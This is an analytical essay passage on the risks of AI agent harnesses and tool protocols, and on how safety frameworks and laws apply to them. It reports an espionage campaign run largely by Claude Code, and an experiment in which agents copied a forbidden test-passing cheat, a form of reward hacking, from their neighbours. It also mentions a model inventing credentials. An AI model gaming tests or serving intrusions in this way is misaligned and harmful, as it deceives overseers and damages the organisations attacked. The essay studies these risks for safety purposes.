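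The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so one bad model update could affect all of them at once. Ten failures a day for a year add up to the same total as 3,650 failures in a single day, but a bank or a hospital could cope with ten a day much more easily.

### An espionage campaign that used Claude Code

The best-known case of harm through wide access came to light in September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic attributes the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps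 four to six important decisions per campaign.

Anthropic lists three things that made the attack possible and had barely existed a year earlier: more intelligent models, models that can act in a loop, and access to software tools, often through MCP. The intelligence comes from the model, while a harness and a tool protocol help supply the other two. Since every phase of the attack needed all three, nobody can say what share of the harm came from the harness.

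State hackers could presumably have attacked the same organisations without AI, given more people and time, so for them Claude Code was mostly a deployment gain. Anthropic thinks less experienced groups could now attempt attacks of this size too. That would be new for those groups, but it would not exceed what the most capable attackers can already do.

Because Anthropic sells Claude Code widely, the attackers could get access to it, but they were also using a service that Anthropic monitors. Over ten days, Anthropic traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and warned the affected organisations, though some of the break-ins had already succeeded. Anthropic would have seen none of this activity if the group had run an open-weight model in its own harness.

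Claude also invented some login details and presented public information as secret. Anthropic regards these errors as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, but better checking in the harness might catch some of them.

### Failures that spread between agents

The calculation above treats each run as separate, but agents that work in teams can copy bad behaviour from one another. For *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) built 12 networks of 256 agents, all running the same OpenAI model. The agents had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test, which they could pass only by using a forbidden cheat. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and one planted agent cheated in every round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Where honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over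 three further rounds.

No agent's weights changed during the experiments, and every agent's instructions forbade the cheat. The agents behaved differently because they received different text, which the harness supplies. In smaller teams, agents shared a record of submitted code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% then cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. One sentence in the instructions, stating that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, led 30 of 68 lone agents to cheat.

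An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record. Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection and limited cheating in the networks to 12%. A harness developer could also try hiding rejected work from other agents.

Spread of this kind can multiply a small number of failures. If each failure leads on average to r more, and r is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − r) times the original number. Ten failures a day would become 20 if r were 0.5 and 100 if r were 0.9. A tenfold increase in use would also bring the total to 100. These values of r are invented, and r would be close to zero for people who use agents separately, because their agents never see each other's work.

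Vaid's results also may not apply to ordinary teams of agents. Most of the experiments began with a planted cheat, and all of them used programming problems with one faulty test. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The results also depended heavily on the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

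### Testing for what users will get later

Developers test models for dangerous abilities before release, but the results depend on the harness used in the test. Suppose an ability becomes dangerous at a success rate of 50%, and a new model scores 35% in the tester's harness, so the developer releases it. Six months later, somebody publishes a harness that adds 20 points. Users can now run a system that scores 55%, which the developer never tested before release.

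A safety buffer is a gap the developer leaves between the score that triggers safeguards and the score at which danger begins. With a buffer of 20 points, safeguards would start at 30%, and the model in the example would have had them from the first day. The drawback is that some harmless models get safeguards too, including any that score 35% and never improve.

The size of the buffer should depend on how fast tools, harnesses and fine-tuning add to a finished model's abilities. Eli and Joel tried to estimate this in an early write-up for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, but they got only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They asked for experiments on how well such improvements combine, and for direct measurements on tests of dangerous abilities instead of general benchmarks.

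Competent harnesses often score about the same, so a tester who starts with a good harness, realistic tools and a large budget has already covered much of the gap. The buffer is then needed mainly for improvements nobody has thought of yet. The budget matters because attackers can often try again. A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

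The developer of a closed model can also retest it when a better harness appears, and then add safeguards or withdraw it. But nobody can recall public or stolen weights. That is why Eli and Joel single out open, stolen and leaked models, and why such models need a larger buffer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026) treats the result of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model may do in real use, because harnesses and testing methods improve. OpenAI also applies safety margins, and has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because it couldn't rule this out. The framework does not quantify the margins.

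### Which rules a new harness would trigger

Some laws and company policies on dangerous AI start to apply when a model is trained, and others when it is released, used inside the company or given access to tools.

The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of such models can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary code of practice, and OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to meet that code. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets out the company's policy on severe risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that a new version was coming.

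Anthropic's equivalent is its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in December.

Both companies have also proposed rules for the whole industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law that would let the government block risky training and would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since suggested shared limits that developers could pass only after showing that their safeguards work, according to an AI-assisted news summary, *OpenAI proposes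 shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Would a harness upgrade alone trigger it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Training | No |
| EU code, as OpenAI applies it | Mostly release, sometimes internal use | Possibly, if it materially increases risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Release for "High" abilities, training for "Critical" ones | Only if new tests move the model up a level |
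| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Ability, or heavy reliance combined with access to sensitive assets | Yes, in principle |
| Amodei's proposed law | Training for the power to block, internal use for the wait | Probably not |
| OpenAI's safety documents | Training | No |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Development past an agreed level | Only if the tests include the harness |

The EU threshold doesn't capture harnesses because running one adds nothing to the computing power used for training. The Act also gives the European Commission discretion to designate models below the threshold, based on criteria that include the tools a model can use and its number of users.

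For a model already covered by the code, OpenAI promises to update its risk report if the reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold. Its examples include further training, a serious incident, and new uses or integrations into OpenAI's own systems that materially increase risk. A new version of Codex could qualify. The examples don't include a harness from an outside company, but the general promise would cover one that clearly undermined the earlier assessment. OpenAI also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating.

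Definitions of danger increasingly include tools. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains the Critical level for cybersecurity by what a model can do "with the right tools and access", and puts Astra at that level. But the main requirement added at the Critical level is to have safeguards in place during development. If a better harness shows that a released model was already at that level, it is too late to meet that requirement.

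Anthropic's policy covers harnesses most clearly, setting thresholds for "AI systems" under the heading "capability or usage". One threshold concerns systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceive. A company could cross it by connecting an existing model to more of its internal systems, without any new training. Another threshold is a doubling of the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes from automated research. The doubling would count whether it came from a new model or a better harness around an old one.

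However, crossing a threshold has limited consequences. For the threshold on reliance and access, Anthropic promises to publish reports on its systems' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk. It recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out catastrophic sabotage, but it does not unconditionally commit to following its industry-wide recommendations.

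If Amodei's waiting period applies only to a much stronger model, a developer could still speed up its research by building a better harness for the model it already uses. The proposed evaluators inside companies might notice this, but stopping it would require a law based on the strength of the whole agent. OpenAI's shared limits have a similar problem, because OpenAI wants to judge them partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A harness can greatly improve an agent without changing its model's perplexity, so only the other tests could detect the improvement.

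Tool access inside a company already triggers some controls. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal uses of its models that involve tools. OpenAI made the change after a July incident involving Hugging Face showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

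Anthropic has acknowledged that rules on release may not be enough. In its October roadmap, it suggests pairing them with measures on the pace of research, and it plans to publish a framework for this by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Monitoring the tool layer

Governments could also monitor the tools available to agents. Stein, whose survey of public MCP tools supplied much of the evidence on MCP's growth, proposes using such surveys as an early warning. A regulator would track which tools appear, whether they can act or only read, how much damage a mistake could do, and how often people download them. If it saw a sudden rise, the regulator would know where to ask companies for interviews and usage data.

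Stein developed the method as part of a collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, with payments as the test case. Financial authorities want to know whether agents will make many more transactions that are hard to reverse, such as cryptocurrency transfers. A rapid increase in payment tools is a reason to look more closely before agents handle a large share of payments. Stein suggests that developers and regulators could require a person to authenticate each of the most consequential actions.

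This kind of monitoring suits exposure risks, because a tool has to exist before agents can misuse it. It is much less useful for capability risks, because the list of tools stays the same if a new harness makes an agent twice as good at using them.

The method also misses a good deal of exposure. Public registries don't list companies' private tools, and Stein suspects that these include some of the highest-stakes ones. Download counts don't show what agents do with a tool, and an agent might use one that controls a web browser for shopping, research or fraud. For such general-purpose tools, Stein suggests tracking the written workflows that people publish, because they give more detail about the task.

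Stein accepts that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed. Regulators would then have to look at agents' actions where they take effect, in payment systems or on websites, and would need a way to tell agents from people.

### More exposure or less time to prepare

Supporters of releasing harnesses and protocols can accept all the harms described so far, which they see as early, mostly small, and visible. The models' abilities exist either way, so if Anthropic had kept Claude Code to itself, states and skilled programmers could have built something similar, while everyone else would have learned less about how agents fail. After the espionage campaign, Anthropic expanded its detection systems and published an account to help other defenders. A harness developer can add a permission check or turn off a tool without retraining the model.

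Keeping a harness private also wouldn't stop it from affecting the company's own research, and outsiders would have less evidence of what it could do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that misaligned models are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If that is right, withholding a product from customers does little to reduce the most serious form of that risk.

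Critics can reply that the main danger is the release's effect on later AI development. Claude Code brings in revenue, attracts investment for larger models, and prompts competitors to work harder on coding agents. Amodei, who thinks a leading company can pull others towards safer practices, concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Stronger models may then arrive before developers know how to control them or governments have rules that cover them.

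On this view, learning from small failures is poor preparation for a capability risk. Engineers learn from a deleted database to keep backups, but they learn little from it about a model that can hide what it is doing. Some harms could also be irreversible the first time they happen. And correcting failures takes time, because people have to build tests, agree on rules and hire inspectors, and a faster pace leaves less time for that work.

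The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much sooner a release makes dangerous abilities appear and how much people learn from it. Suppose a dangerous ability is 500 days away and a release brings it forward by 10. Safety work in the remaining 490 days then has to go about 2% faster to compensate (500/490), and experience with real agents could plausibly speed it up that much. If the release brings the ability forward by 100 days, the work has to go 25% faster (500/400), which is much less plausible. Nobody has measured either quantity for Claude Code or MCP, but a protocol that mostly saves programmers from writing connections probably brings dangerous abilities forward less than a harness that helps fund and build the next model.
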